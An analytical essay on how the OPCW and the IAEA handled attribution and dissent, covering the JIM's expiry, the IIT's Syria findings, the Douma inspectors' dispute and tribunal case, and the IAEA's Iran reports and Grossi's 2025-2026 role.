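If the JIM's mandate had been open-ended, Russia would have needed a new resolution to close it, which takes nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France. Russia never had more than four votes on its side in the autumn of 2017. Because the mandate expired unless the Security Council renewed it, Russia could end the JIM with its veto alone. Mulet lost his post when the JIM ceased to exist, so supporters of the accused state did not have to dismiss him or even accuse him of anything. The legal protection against dismissal that José Bustani won in 2003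 would therefore not have helped Mulet.

A state can also damage an inspectorate by delaying the renewal of its mandate. The JIM lost months of work and part of its staff because of the delay in 2016, even though its mandate was renewed.

The argument for giving the JIM an expiry date is that it might not have existed without one. Russia could have vetoed the resolution in 2015 but voted for it. A government will more readily agree to an investigation of its ally if it knows it can stop the investigation later. The JIM's supporters got two years of findings they might not otherwise have had.

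The report on Khan Shaykhun came out on schedule, but the vetoes prevented the reports that would have followed. Sweden told the Council in October that there were still 60 cases of alleged chemical weapons use in Syria. More attacks took place after the JIM closed, at Saraqib in February 2018 and at Douma in April.

### How the OPCW's members went around the veto

On 29 May 2018 Britain and a group of allies asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference. More than 64 countries approved the request in early June, giving Britain the third of the membership it needed (Sanders-Zakre (2018), *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). A British minister told Parliament that it was the first special session held at a member's request since 2002 (Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018)). The United States had used the 2002 session to dismiss Bustani.

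McLeish's *Chemical weapons: Arms control and disarmament*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, gives the 27 June vote as 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions. The members had already defeated five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes. India, South Africa and the Philippines voted no alongside Syria's allies.

As in 2002, the decision needed two-thirds of the yes and no votes, in this case 71 of 106. The 82 states in favour were only 42 per cent of the OPCW's 193 members, and six short of two-thirds of the 132 states that voted or abstained. The decision would have failed if 18 of the 26 abstaining states had voted against it. The rule that made it easy to remove a Director-General also allowed member states to strengthen the secretariat against the wishes of two permanent members of the Security Council.

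Under the decision, the secretariat must identify the perpetrators of an attack in Syria if the Fact-Finding Mission finds that the attack happened or probably happened and the JIM has not issued a report on it. Elsewhere, the Director-General may help a member identify the perpetrators of an attack on its territory if that member asks. In its 2025 report on the gas grenades in Ukraine, the OPCW nonetheless did not say who was responsible.

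### Who has the right to attribute

Russia objected that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is an important part of that power. Iran argued that the Convention does not give the Director-General or the secretariat any right to attribute responsibility. Syria raised eight objections, including that the sponsors had won the vote by threats and intimidation. Opponents later said the members would have had to amend the Convention to grant that right.

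Russia confused attribution with punishment. Saying which air force dropped a bomb does not coerce anybody, and the secretariat cannot impose penalties. The decision refers to the Security Council's "primary responsibility" for peace and security, which does not mean exclusive responsibility. Russia was right, however, that attribution can be the first step towards a penalty. In 2021, OPCW member states suspended Syria's voting rights after the secretariat had attributed chemical attacks to its air force.

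Iran's argument is stronger because the Convention does not mention attribution by the secretariat. Supporters of the power relied on broader clauses in Article VIII, which allow the Conference to take decisions on any question within the Convention's scope and require it to review compliance. The secretariat must also report doubts about compliance that arise in its verification work. It would be odd if a body responsible for reviewing compliance could learn that a chemical attack had taken place on a member's territory but could not ask who carried it out. Still, these clauses support the power only by implication, and no court has ruled on the question. A treaty for a new inspectorate could avoid this dispute by explicitly granting the power of attribution.

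The opponents then turned to the budget. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on the programme for 2019, which included money for the new task. The vote was 27 in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions, one short of the 28 votes required. The Conference approved the budget in November by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. It also rejected a proposal by China and Russia for a working group to review how the secretariat would carry out the decision. The power of attribution has no expiry date, but members must keep approving money for it, so opponents can resist it again at each budget vote.

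The OPCW also faced a cruder form of pressure in 2018. On 13 April, the Dutch intelligence service stopped four Russian military intelligence officers who were preparing to break into the OPCW's computer networks from nearby, and expelled them. The secretariat found no sign that they had obtained any information.

### The Investigation and Identification Team

The Director-General set up the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in June 2019. That was 19 months after the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) closed. The team has published five reports.

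| Published | Attack | Chemical | Who the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian helicopter of the elite Tiger Forces |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
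| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian helicopter under the Tiger Forces' control |

The finding on Douma, where 43 people died, is the most disputed because some OPCW inspectors had dissented from the earlier fact-finding report.

The team passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors. It cannot convict anybody or make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe something, based on sufficient and reliable information. International commissions of inquiry usually use this standard, which is lower than the one a criminal court requires for a conviction.

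The report on Kafr Zeita, OPCW (2026), shows the method in detail. The team started from the Fact-Finding Mission's conclusion that someone had used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon in the town, then drew up four scenarios. In one, somebody had released a chemical on the spot and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack. In another, there was no chemical, only an empty cylinder and people pretending to be ill. The other two were delivery from the air and delivery by some other means.

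The cylinder had been in the OPCW's custody since April 2017. Chemists examined its internal corrosion, its paint and the remains of its brass valve, partly to test the claim that the incident was staged. A ballistics expert helped assess how the cylinder could have reached its resting place, and the investigation included simulations of more than 40,000 trajectories. The team also assessed 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files. It consulted nine outside experts and specialists, and none of those who supplied its examinations and technical assessments had worked on the incident before.

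The team concluded that a helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped at least one cylinder near a hospital in a cave system, injuring 35 people whom the team could name. It considered the former Syrian government's view that a chemical attack in an open valley would have been militarily pointless, but could obtain no concrete information to support that government's positions. The public version of the team's report omits the names of the officer in command and even Assad.

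This procedure answers the charge of staging much better than a general assurance, because a critic can see which alternatives the team considered and how it tested them. But the investigation began more than seven years after the attack, and the team could not compel anyone to give evidence. It never went to Kafr Zeita, because it had no access to Syria until Assad fell, and security and logistics prevented a visit afterwards. The experts advised that after so much time and damage, the site was unlikely to reveal more about the perpetrators.

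### What access after Assad has confirmed

Assad fled on 8 December 2024, and the new government promised full access to the OPCW's investigators. In September 2025 it gave the IIT documents about Kafr Zeita, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations.

The clearest result concerns Syria's weapons declaration, which the secretariat had reported for years was incomplete. Assad's government had declared 26 locations. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), more than 100 others may have had a role in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. Buried barrels at another site contained chemical warfare agents. Syria amended its declaration in June.

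These discoveries show that the secretariat was right to doubt the declaration. They also make the attributions more plausible, because Assad's government had denied that it still had chemical weapons. But an undeclared bomb in a depot does not show who bombed Khan Shaykhun or Ltamenah. Orders, flight records and testimony could provide much stronger evidence, and in May the secretariat was still processing the documents and planning more interviews.

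The new government, which came to power by defeating Assad, also gains from proof of his crimes, so the investigators have to authenticate its documents as carefully as they would have checked his. Physical evidence is easier to verify if it stays in place, but by May 2026 the Syrian army was investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo.

The work also depends on voluntary contributions. By May 2026 governments had given or pledged €64.3 million to the OPCW's trust fund for its Syria missions. The contributors included the United States, most European countries and Japan, but not Russia or China. The OPCW estimated that it would need another €12.5 million for 2027. Donors could halt much of the work by ending their contributions, without opposing the mandate, and relying mainly on one camp for money gives the other camp grounds for complaint.

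### Syria's vote and Russia's seat

The IIT's first report led the OPCW to suspend a member's rights for the first time. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and correct its declaration. Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office (Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). Syria remained a member, bound by all its obligations.

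The Conference had decided that Syria would automatically regain its rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had done everything required. In November 2025 the members changed the rule to let the Council restore the rights on the basis of progress, and the Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 issues the secretariat had raised were still unresolved ten days before that decision.

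The members respected the Director-General's independence. They wanted to reward the new government, so they changed the political consequence for Syria without asking the Director-General to certify that it had finished when it had not.

Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Council in November 2023, when it failed to win re-election for the first time in the organisation's history, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). It received 65 votes and needed 66, TASS reported. Its vote fell to 56 in 2024, 51 in 2025 and 46 on 24 November 2026, when Estonia and Poland took the two Eastern European seats, according to Sputnik and the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

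The war in Ukraine probably contributed more to these defeats than the vetoes over Syria did, since Russia kept its seat for years after 2017. In 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry said its evidence about a Russian gas grenade had been a crucial argument against Russia's candidacy (Ukrainska Pravda (2024)).

After the 2026 vote, Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with common military and political interests would hold more than a third of the Council's seats. Fourteen of the 41 members can block a decision, so such a group could do so by voting together. Thompson's reasoning also implies that outsiders would give less weight to the Council's decisions. But all member states vote to fill these seats, and Russia can still speak in the Council and vote in the Conference, which gave the secretariat its power to name perpetrators.

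## The dispute inside the OPCW over Douma

On 7 April 2018 more than 40 people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, in what witnesses described as a gas attack. The United States, Britain and France blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and bombed Syrian targets a week later. In March 2019 the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two inspectors who had worked on the case, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, objected that the OPCW had left out evidence against this conclusion. Their complaint was damaging because three permanent members of the Security Council had already used force over the accusation, and a finding of no attack would have embarrassed them.

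### The evidence behind the March 2019 report

The inspectors reached Douma two weeks after the attack, when the dead had already been buried. The secretariat considered exhuming bodies, but Syria set conditions, and the secretariat dropped the idea because so much time had passed. The figure of 43 deaths therefore comes from witnesses, although videos and photographs show most of the bodies. OPCW (2019) explains this and much of the other evidence in written answers to Syria and Russia.

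The main physical evidence was two yellow industrial gas cylinders. One lay on a rooftop terrace, over a hole in the concrete, in the building where most of the victims had died. The other lay on a bed in a different building, under a hole in the roof. Three outside experts from three countries modelled the impacts separately and concluded that the cylinders could have made both holes. The one on the terrace had apparently hit the roof and walls above it first, which slowed it enough that it broke the terrace floor but did not fall through. The team also considered an explosion as the cause, but found none of the fragments that an explosive device would normally leave.

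Two laboratories analysed 44 of the 129 samples. They found no nerve agent but did find chlorinated organic compounds, which can form when chlorine reacts with materials such as wood. The wood sample containing the most was a damp slat from under the cylinder on the bed. Russia pointed out that the two laboratories' results for these compounds matched in only one of 33 environmental samples. The OPCW replied that it considered each laboratory's findings "factual", which does not explain why they differed.

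The team also interviewed 39 witnesses, 26 of them outside Syria. Eleven said the gas had affected them.

Russia did not dispute that there might have been chlorine on the cylinders. It argued that somebody had put them there by hand.

### What changed between the drafts

Whelan, a chemist, was the main author of the first draft of an interim report in June 2018. Senior officials then produced a shorter version. Without annexes, the first draft had 30 pages, the shorter version 16 and the published report 11, according to *Leaked OPCW documents*, a comparison by al-bab, a website critical of the dissenters. On 22 June one of the first draft's authors emailed the Director-General's chief of cabinet to protest that selective omissions had introduced "an unintended bias", and objected in particular to three changes of wording.

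| Management's draft, June 2018 | Objection in the email | Final report, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The cylinders were the "likely" source of the chemical | There was not enough evidence to say so | The cylinders were a "possible" source |
| Samples contained "high levels" of chlorinated compounds | Most contained only traces, some as low as 1–2 parts per billion | Levels were "raised" near the cylinders, but not "high" |
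| "Reactive chlorine-containing chemical" | This was technically wrong | A chemical "containing reactive chlorine" |

The objector eventually won all three points. Much of the missing text also reappeared in the final report, which is evidence against a plan to suppress it. But management's draft would have misled readers if the OPCW had published it unchanged.

One omission fits neither side's account. The first draft described how gas from the rooftop cylinder could have spread down the stairwell, but according to al-bab, neither published report includes this passage. An official trying to build a case against Syria would have wanted to keep it. Russia later asked how 60 to 70 kilograms of chlorine escaping on the fourth floor could have killed people who were mostly on the first and second. The OPCW answered that it had not tried to relate the number of deaths to the amount of gas because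 it did not know enough about the building's condition and layout, the air circulation or the number of people present.

In early July the team argued about the concentrations again. The day before publication, the team leader deleted a sentence saying that the samples contained only traces of the compounds. A colleague asked whether he was "unilaterally deciding" this against the team's advice. He replied that most of the team supported him and that he was entitled to decide alone. Another member proposed a compromise, warning that one side would misuse the result if the report left out the word "trace" and the other would if the report included it.

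The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) says that Whelan agreed in writing to the interim report as published. That answers the charge that the OPCW published the interim report over his objections, but he left in August 2018 and never agreed to the final one. Whelan still maintains that the levels of some compounds were no higher than one would expect in nature. Samples from unaffected parts of Douma could have settled this, but the mission does not appear to have taken any. In Ukraine in 2025, the OPCW's laboratories did have a control sample of soil to compare with the other samples.

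### The missing toxicologists

Whelan's strongest complaint concerns a visit to German military toxicologists in June 2018. *Highly Protected* (Maté, 2026) describes leaked records in which the toxicologists said the victims' rapid collapse and heavy foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine poisoning. The head of the OPCW's laboratory noted that they had also raised the possibility of a staged attack. The final report did not mention their opinion or the visit. Maté, a journalist who has campaigned for the two inspectors, quotes the OPCW as later acknowledging, in a legal dispute with Whelan, that the report omitted this information.

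The final report conceded that it was "not currently possible" to link the symptoms to a specific chemical. But a reader would take this to mean the experts were unsure, when some had apparently said the deaths did not look like chlorine poisoning. The OPCW may have had good scientific reasons to prefer later advice. If so, it should have described the earlier opinion and given those reasons.

The omission is not evidence that rebels staged the attack. Whelan's first draft, written after the German visit, said only that some symptoms were inconsistent with chlorine. It listed a "non chemical-related incident" as one possibility and found too little evidence to decide. Whelan says his later letters to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, were about bias in the investigation and did not dispute that an attack had happened.

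In January 2023 the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which member states had created to name perpetrators, blamed the attack on a Syrian helicopter from Dumayr airbase. The team consulted another toxicologist, who found the symptoms "overall, consistent" with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed only selected witness accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos. The 2023 report strengthened the case against Syria, because a separate team had re-examined the attack. But if Maté's description is right, the team missed the best opportunity to explain why two sets of specialists disagreed.

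### Henderson's study of the cylinders

Henderson was an engineer who had led inspections in the OPCW's early years. By his account, managers assigned him to analyse the cylinders and then excluded him from the work without explanation. He carried on with help from university engineers. His 15-page assessment, dated 27 February 2019, concluded that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. It appeared on a website in May 2019, ten weeks after the final report.

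The OPCW gave two reasons for leaving out Henderson's study. One was that he had played only a minor supporting role and had not seen the witness interviews, laboratory results or outside experts' assessments. This is a serious weakness, but it arose partly because management took him off the work. An unnamed supporter wrote that Henderson had been the only engineer on the team and had gone to Douma three times. The OPCW replied that his name did not appear on the mission's mandates.

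The other reason was that "manually placed" cylinders pointed towards a culprit, and the Fact-Finding Mission was not allowed to assign blame. This argument is weak because either finding would cast suspicion on one side, on the rebels if the cylinders had been placed on a roof by hand and on the side with aircraft if they had fallen from a great height. The mission published the experts' view that the cylinders could have crashed through the concrete, so it could also have published the contrary view without naming anyone. Henderson did agree to pass his study to the team that was allowed to assign blame.

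Russia made a similar case, but its calculation was doubtful. It said that helicopters would have flown at 2,000 metres or more, and that a cylinder falling from there would have hit the roof at about 200 metres per second and done far more damage. That is the speed after a fall of 2,000 metres in a vacuum. Air resistance would have slowed the cylinder, by an amount that depends on its weight and whether it tumbled. The OPCW replied that its experts had worked backwards from the damage without assuming a height. It could have answered more convincingly by publishing their full calculations.

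### Exclusion and alleged American pressure

In a memo to Arias two weeks after the final report, Henderson wrote that about 20 inspectors were concerned about it. He said that only one of the people who wrote it had worked in Douma. The Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW's attacks on Douma whistleblowers* cites an email from a third official supporting the complaint that managers had suppressed evidence. Since most of these inspectors never spoke publicly, outsiders cannot tell how many shared Henderson's conclusion and how many merely disliked how managers had treated colleagues.

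The OPCW answered that the mission did most of its analysis in the last seven months, after both men had stopped working on it. This explains why the authors changed, but not why the new authors could not have consulted the people who had seen the sites.

The dissenters' gravest allegation is that American officials met members of the drafting team in early July 2018 and told them that Syria had carried out a chlorine attack. The allegation rests on the dissenters' testimony. In the emails from that week that al-bab quotes, one inspector mentions "pressures and expectations from all sides" but does not name a government. The OPCW's general position is that the mission may study information from any source, so governments may give it evidence, and Syria also sent it material about the cylinders. But it would be improper for a government that had just bombed Syria to tell the drafters privately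 what conclusion to reach, even if that conclusion was right. Inspectorates could prevent such disputes by recording every meeting between a government and a report's drafters and listing it in the report.

The nationality of the Director-General's senior staff also invited suspicion. The chief of cabinet who received the protest of June 2018, under Arias's predecessor, was British. In 2019 the chief of cabinet was a former French representative to the OPCW who, according to Whelan, had been in that role when France joined the air strikes. Whelan had to go through him to request a meeting with Arias. An inspector with a complaint about Western influence would reasonably have preferred to take it to someone else, though their nationalities do not show that either man favoured his government.

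### The confidentiality inquiry and the tribunal

Whelan wrote to Arias in March and April 2019. Arias replied in June. He reminded Whelan of his secrecy agreement but, by Whelan's account, addressed none of his scientific points. In August Whelan emailed two former colleagues who had gone to Germany with him. The chief of cabinet told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person".

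By then Arias had opened an inquiry into the leak of Henderson's study. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people, but neither Henderson nor Whelan cooperated. In February 2020 the OPCW reported that both had committed "deliberate and premeditated" breaches of confidentiality. Henderson had given the university engineers a USB drive containing secret documents and had misled them about his authority to hire them. Whelan had discussed secret information with staff who did not need to know it. The investigators did not have enough evidence to conclude that either man had leaked the study to the website.

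Arias told member states that the two inspectors "are not whistleblowers" and that their conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong", according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them*. The inquiry had examined how they handled documents and did not test their chemistry or engineering, so its findings could not show whether their technical conclusions were right. Arias announced both judgments together, which made the disciplinary case look like a response to their scientific claims.

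Whelan, whom the OPCW had barred from working there again, challenged his punishment before the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which had ruled for José Bustani in 2003. He won, although the judgment attracted little attention until 30 April 2026. Transcend Media Service's *Highly Protected* (2026) identifies it as Judgment 5122. His supporters and critics largely agree about the outcome:

- According to Almassian, in *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the Tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 because it had not properly told Whelan what the charges were.
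- Almassian puts the award at €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. al-bab gives the same figure for damages and adds that Whelan had initially sought €350,000.
- Both say that the Tribunal did not settle the dispute over what happened in Douma.

Maté says the OPCW has to withdraw the decision against Whelan, while al-bab says it may also have to withdraw the published report of the inquiry, which was still on the OPCW's website in the spring of 2026. The two sides disagree more sharply about what the case means. Whelan presents the OPCW's statements to the Tribunal as confirmation that it withheld critical evidence. Those statements are useful evidence of what the organisation left out, but they are one party's arguments in an employment dispute. By these accounts, the judges found that the OPCW had treated Whelan unfairly, but not that he was right about the gas.

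### Bustani and the Security Council

Bustani supported the inspectors. On 5 October 2020 Russia, which held the Security Council's rotating presidency, invited him to brief the Council on Douma. Western members objected that he had left the OPCW long before the Syrian war and had no direct knowledge of the investigation. The Council held a procedural vote on the invitation, which needed nine votes and could not be vetoed. The invitation failed, with Russia, China and South Africa in favour, six members against and six abstaining.

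The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Belgium and Estonia opposed letting Bustani speak. All but France and Estonia had also voted to dismiss him in 2002. Their objection was reasonable, since he could not have testified about the samples or the cylinders. But he could have spoken about how a Director-General should treat dissenting inspectors. Russia's ambassador read out Bustani's statement anyway, which urged the OPCW to hear the inspectors out. Blocking him kept nothing secret and gave Russia evidence for its claim that Western governments were afraid of the debate.

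### How an inspectorate can handle disagreement

Someone has to decide what a report says when scientists disagree, as they often do, because a head who published nothing until they all agreed would give every inspector a veto. But when a report omits dissent, it can be hard to tell whether the head is independent, since a head may leave dissent out either to keep the report clear or to please a government.

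The less often independent heads hide dissent, the more the omission should make outsiders suspect capture. For example, outsiders might start with a 5 per cent suspicion that the head is captured and assume that a captured head always hides dissent. If independent heads also hide it 80 per cent of the time, a leak revealing the omission should raise the suspicion only to about 6 per cent, but if they hide it 20 per cent of the time, it should rise to 21 per cent. With the other figures used earlier for an honest inspectorate, the chance of a violation after a positive report would fall from 48 per cent to 45 per cent in the first case and 27 per cent in the second.

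By this reasoning, the omissions over Douma are weak evidence of capture, because secrecy was normal at the OPCW, which forbids staff to talk about their work without permission, even after they leave (al-bab's *Denying the Obvious*). But the same secrecy deprives an independent head of an easy way to prove independence, since a captured head would avoid regularly publishing objections.

A dissenting annex is the simplest way to do this. The OPCW could have attached a few pages each by Henderson and Whelan to its March 2019 report, with the outside experts' replies. The leaks would then have had little news value, and member states could have compared the arguments. International judges publish separate opinions without destroying confidence in their courts. Unlike judges, inspectors often need anonymity for their safety, so the annex should not name them.

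A government could also encourage an inspector to dissent in order to discredit a finding. al-bab suspects that Russia had seen Henderson's study before it leaked, because a Russian note of April 2019 made very similar points, but both may just have looked at the same photographs. The head could limit the risk by fixing the list of team members at the start, letting only them write annexes and requiring them to give technical reasons. Whelan's case shows that the right to write one should also cover people who leave before the final report, at least for the parts they worked on.

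Outside review would help more when the two sides cannot agree on the science. The OPCW consulted outside experts, but it chose them itself, did not name them and asked them for new analyses. A review panel would instead compare Henderson's calculations with those of the experts and report where they differed. The panel would need full access to the secret evidence, and its members should have advised neither side. The head whose report is in dispute should not choose the panel alone, because its independence would depend on who chose it. The review would also take time, which matters if an attack might be repeated.

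Publishing data lets outsiders do some of this work without anyone's permission. The OPCW had good reasons to protect witnesses, and it refused to share their blood samples because the samples could identify them. Those reasons do not apply to the weight of a cylinder, the assumed strength of a roof or the concentration of a compound in a wood sample. With these figures, engineers in any country could have rerun the simulations, and chemists could have debated the traces. The figures could not have settled the dispute over symptoms, which depends on medical evidence and on witnesses who may be in danger.

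Some critics think inspectors should publish such evidence themselves. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* argues that a duty to expose a staged attack would override their secrecy agreements. But an inspector may be mistaken about a cover-up, and a leaked file can expose a witness before anyone discovers the mistake. A better rule would let inspectors take an objection to a reviewer outside the head's office, who could see the secret material and would have to answer in writing. Whelan asked to meet Arias and offered to travel to the Netherlands. A reviewer could have examined the German toxicologists' opinion in 2019, before the dispute reached a tribunal that had no power to decide whether the toxicologists were right.

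## The IAEA and Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 31 May 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, sent the agency's Board of Governors a report on Iran. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the next morning Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Iran accused Grossi of preparing the attack. The United States joined the bombing later that month, and a second war broke out on 28 February 2026. Grossi was also running for UN Secretary-General that year, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto his candidacy.

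### What the agency found and what the Board made of it

The Board, not Grossi, chose the report's subject and deadline. In November 2024 it ordered a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran, due by spring 2025 at the latest, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025).

The agency's inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three sites that Iran had never declared. Its main conclusion was that Iran had run a secret, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and it could not tell whether material from that programme was still outside safeguards. The agency saw "no credible indications" of an ongoing undeclared programme of that kind, a passage that the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* called critical. But Iran had accumulated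 more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and Grossi said he could not give an assurance that its programme was exclusively peaceful until it answered the agency's questions.

Being unable to rule out a weapons programme is easily confused with finding one, and Grossi did little to prevent that confusion. His speech to the Board on 9 June, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, dealt with Iran's old programme, its stockpile and its evasions. He urged a diplomatic solution, and he hid nothing, since the governors had the full report. But in the passage on Iran he did not repeat that the agency saw no credible indications of a current programme, which was the finding that mattered most to anyone deciding whether an attack was urgent.

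The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution that followed. DW reported that 19 governors voted for it on 12 June, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 governors abstained and two did not vote. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) declares Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material to be non-compliance. It cites Iran's past secret programme but, like Grossi's speech, omits the finding about the present. The Board supported the talks then under way between Washington and Tehran, did not call for force, and put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council.

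### Iran's charge that the report prepared the attack

Iran's mission in Vienna objected to the report on 3 June 2025, ten days before the first bombs fell. *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls the report's content, tone and scope "highly objectionable". It complains that the agency reopened questions the Board closed in 2015, although the Board had itself asked about "past and present" issues. It also says that the agency published some allegations without first putting them to Iran. If so, that was unfair, because an inspectorate should hear the accused state's answer before it reports.

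Iran's main complaint was that the assessments came "entirely" from documents supplied by Israel. The agency did use information from other states, and Iran had reason to distrust information from an enemy. But the inspectors themselves had found the uranium particles. Iran blamed sabotage for the particles and admitted it had no other explanation.

The accusation became much graver after the strikes. Okaz reported that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said Grossi had betrayed the non-proliferation regime and made the agency a partner in an unjust aggression. Yousry Abushady, a former IAEA inspector, took a similar view in an interview with Iran's state-run Press TV, *IAEA report in May 2025 became pretext for US-Israeli attacks against Iran* (2026).

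Rajab Safarov, the head of a centre for the study of modern Iran, set out the fullest version of the charge in September 2026 for the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. He relies mostly on timing, since Israel attacked with more than 200 aircraft within hours of the Board's vote. But an operation of that size takes far longer than a night to prepare, and Safarov himself writes that everything was ready and only a formal pretext was missing. The vote may have helped Israel choose the day or justify the attack, but it was probably not the reason for it. Safarov also quotes Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, as saying that people in Vienna had worked on Grossi to get negative wording into the report, but Safarov offers no other evidence for this.

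Grossi replied on CNN that his report "could hardly be a basis for military action" and that an attack was "a political decision that has nothing to do with what we are saying" (News Sniffer's *UN watchdog report ‘hardly’ justification for attack on Iran*). He was right that governments made that decision, but they did use his report to build their case. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that if nobody stopped Iran it "could produce a nuclear weapon in a very short time" (World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*). The stockpile in Grossi's report gave some support to the claim that Iran could do this, but nothing in the agency's findings showed that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

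American intelligence agencies had also seen no evidence that Iran was working towards a nuclear bomb, according to *IAEA Chief Says There’s ‘No Proof’ Iran Working Toward a Nuclear Bomb*. President Trump nevertheless said in mid-June that he thought Iran had been very close to having one, and American aircraft struck its underground nuclear sites on 21 June.

### What Grossi said and what his inspectors could see

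Grossi has commented on Iran's intentions many times since, while his inspectors have seen less and less. The table adds statements reported by the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw, in Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran uranium enough for ten bombs* (2025), and in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

| Date | Statement by Grossi or the agency | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | "No credible indications" of an ongoing undeclared structured programme | Declared sites |
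| Mid-June 2025 | No "proof of a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon" | Ended by the close of the month |
| 22 October 2025 | Enough uranium for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but no evidence that it sought one | Some undamaged sites |
| 30 October 2025 | "There is no nuclear weapon program because we have been inspecting" | Some undamaged sites |
| September 2026 | The lack of information is a "serious proliferation concern" | None of the bombed sites |

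Grossi's position hardly changed between May and October 2025, except that on 30 October he went further than his evidence allowed. By then Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for four months, and nobody at the agency knew where the enriched uranium was. He could justifiably have said that he had seen no sign of a weapons programme. His overstatement favoured Iran, which is hard to reconcile with the view that he was working for Washington.

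Iran began restricting access soon after the strikes. An IAEA report of September 2025 recorded that a law of 2 July 2025 had suspended cooperation with the agency. Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November (IAEA, 2025). According to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025), the Board then passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume.

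The war of 2026 made matters worse. On 10 June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution condemning Iran's continued non-compliance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the text of that resolution, notes that the agency could draw no conclusion about Iran's previously declared nuclear material. The following week the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum in which they agreed in principle on ending the war. Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026).

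Inspections did not go ahead at the bombed sites. In September Iran called routine inspections under continuous aggression "irrational" and "materially impracticable", according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). Iran's fear is understandable, since a record of what survived the bombing would also help anyone planning to bomb again. But safeguards exist to prevent hundreds of kilograms of nearly weapons-grade uranium from going missing. In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

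At that meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's judgement that there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Trump had dismissed the agency's view in June 2025 that there was no proof of a weapons programme, but his diplomats now used Grossi's authority to press for access.

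Grossi also faced death threats and accusations of treason from Iran, according to *Rafael Grossi*, published in June 2026 by Perfil in his native Argentina. Such threats might lead an inspectorate head to soften a report, or to harden one out of anger.

### The race for Secretary-General

The Security Council tests support for the candidates in secret straw polls. Since October 2026, the permanent members have used red ballots so that candidates can see how many potential vetoes they face. In the first poll with red ballots, on 16 October, Grossi was one of three leading candidates, each opposed by two permanent members (ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026)). On 20 November, before that day's poll, Goldberg still counted him among three real contenders (*A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General* (2026)).

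By the tenth poll, on 30 November, he had fallen behind. ABC News gives the figures for the top candidates and for Grossi:

| Candidate | In favour | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
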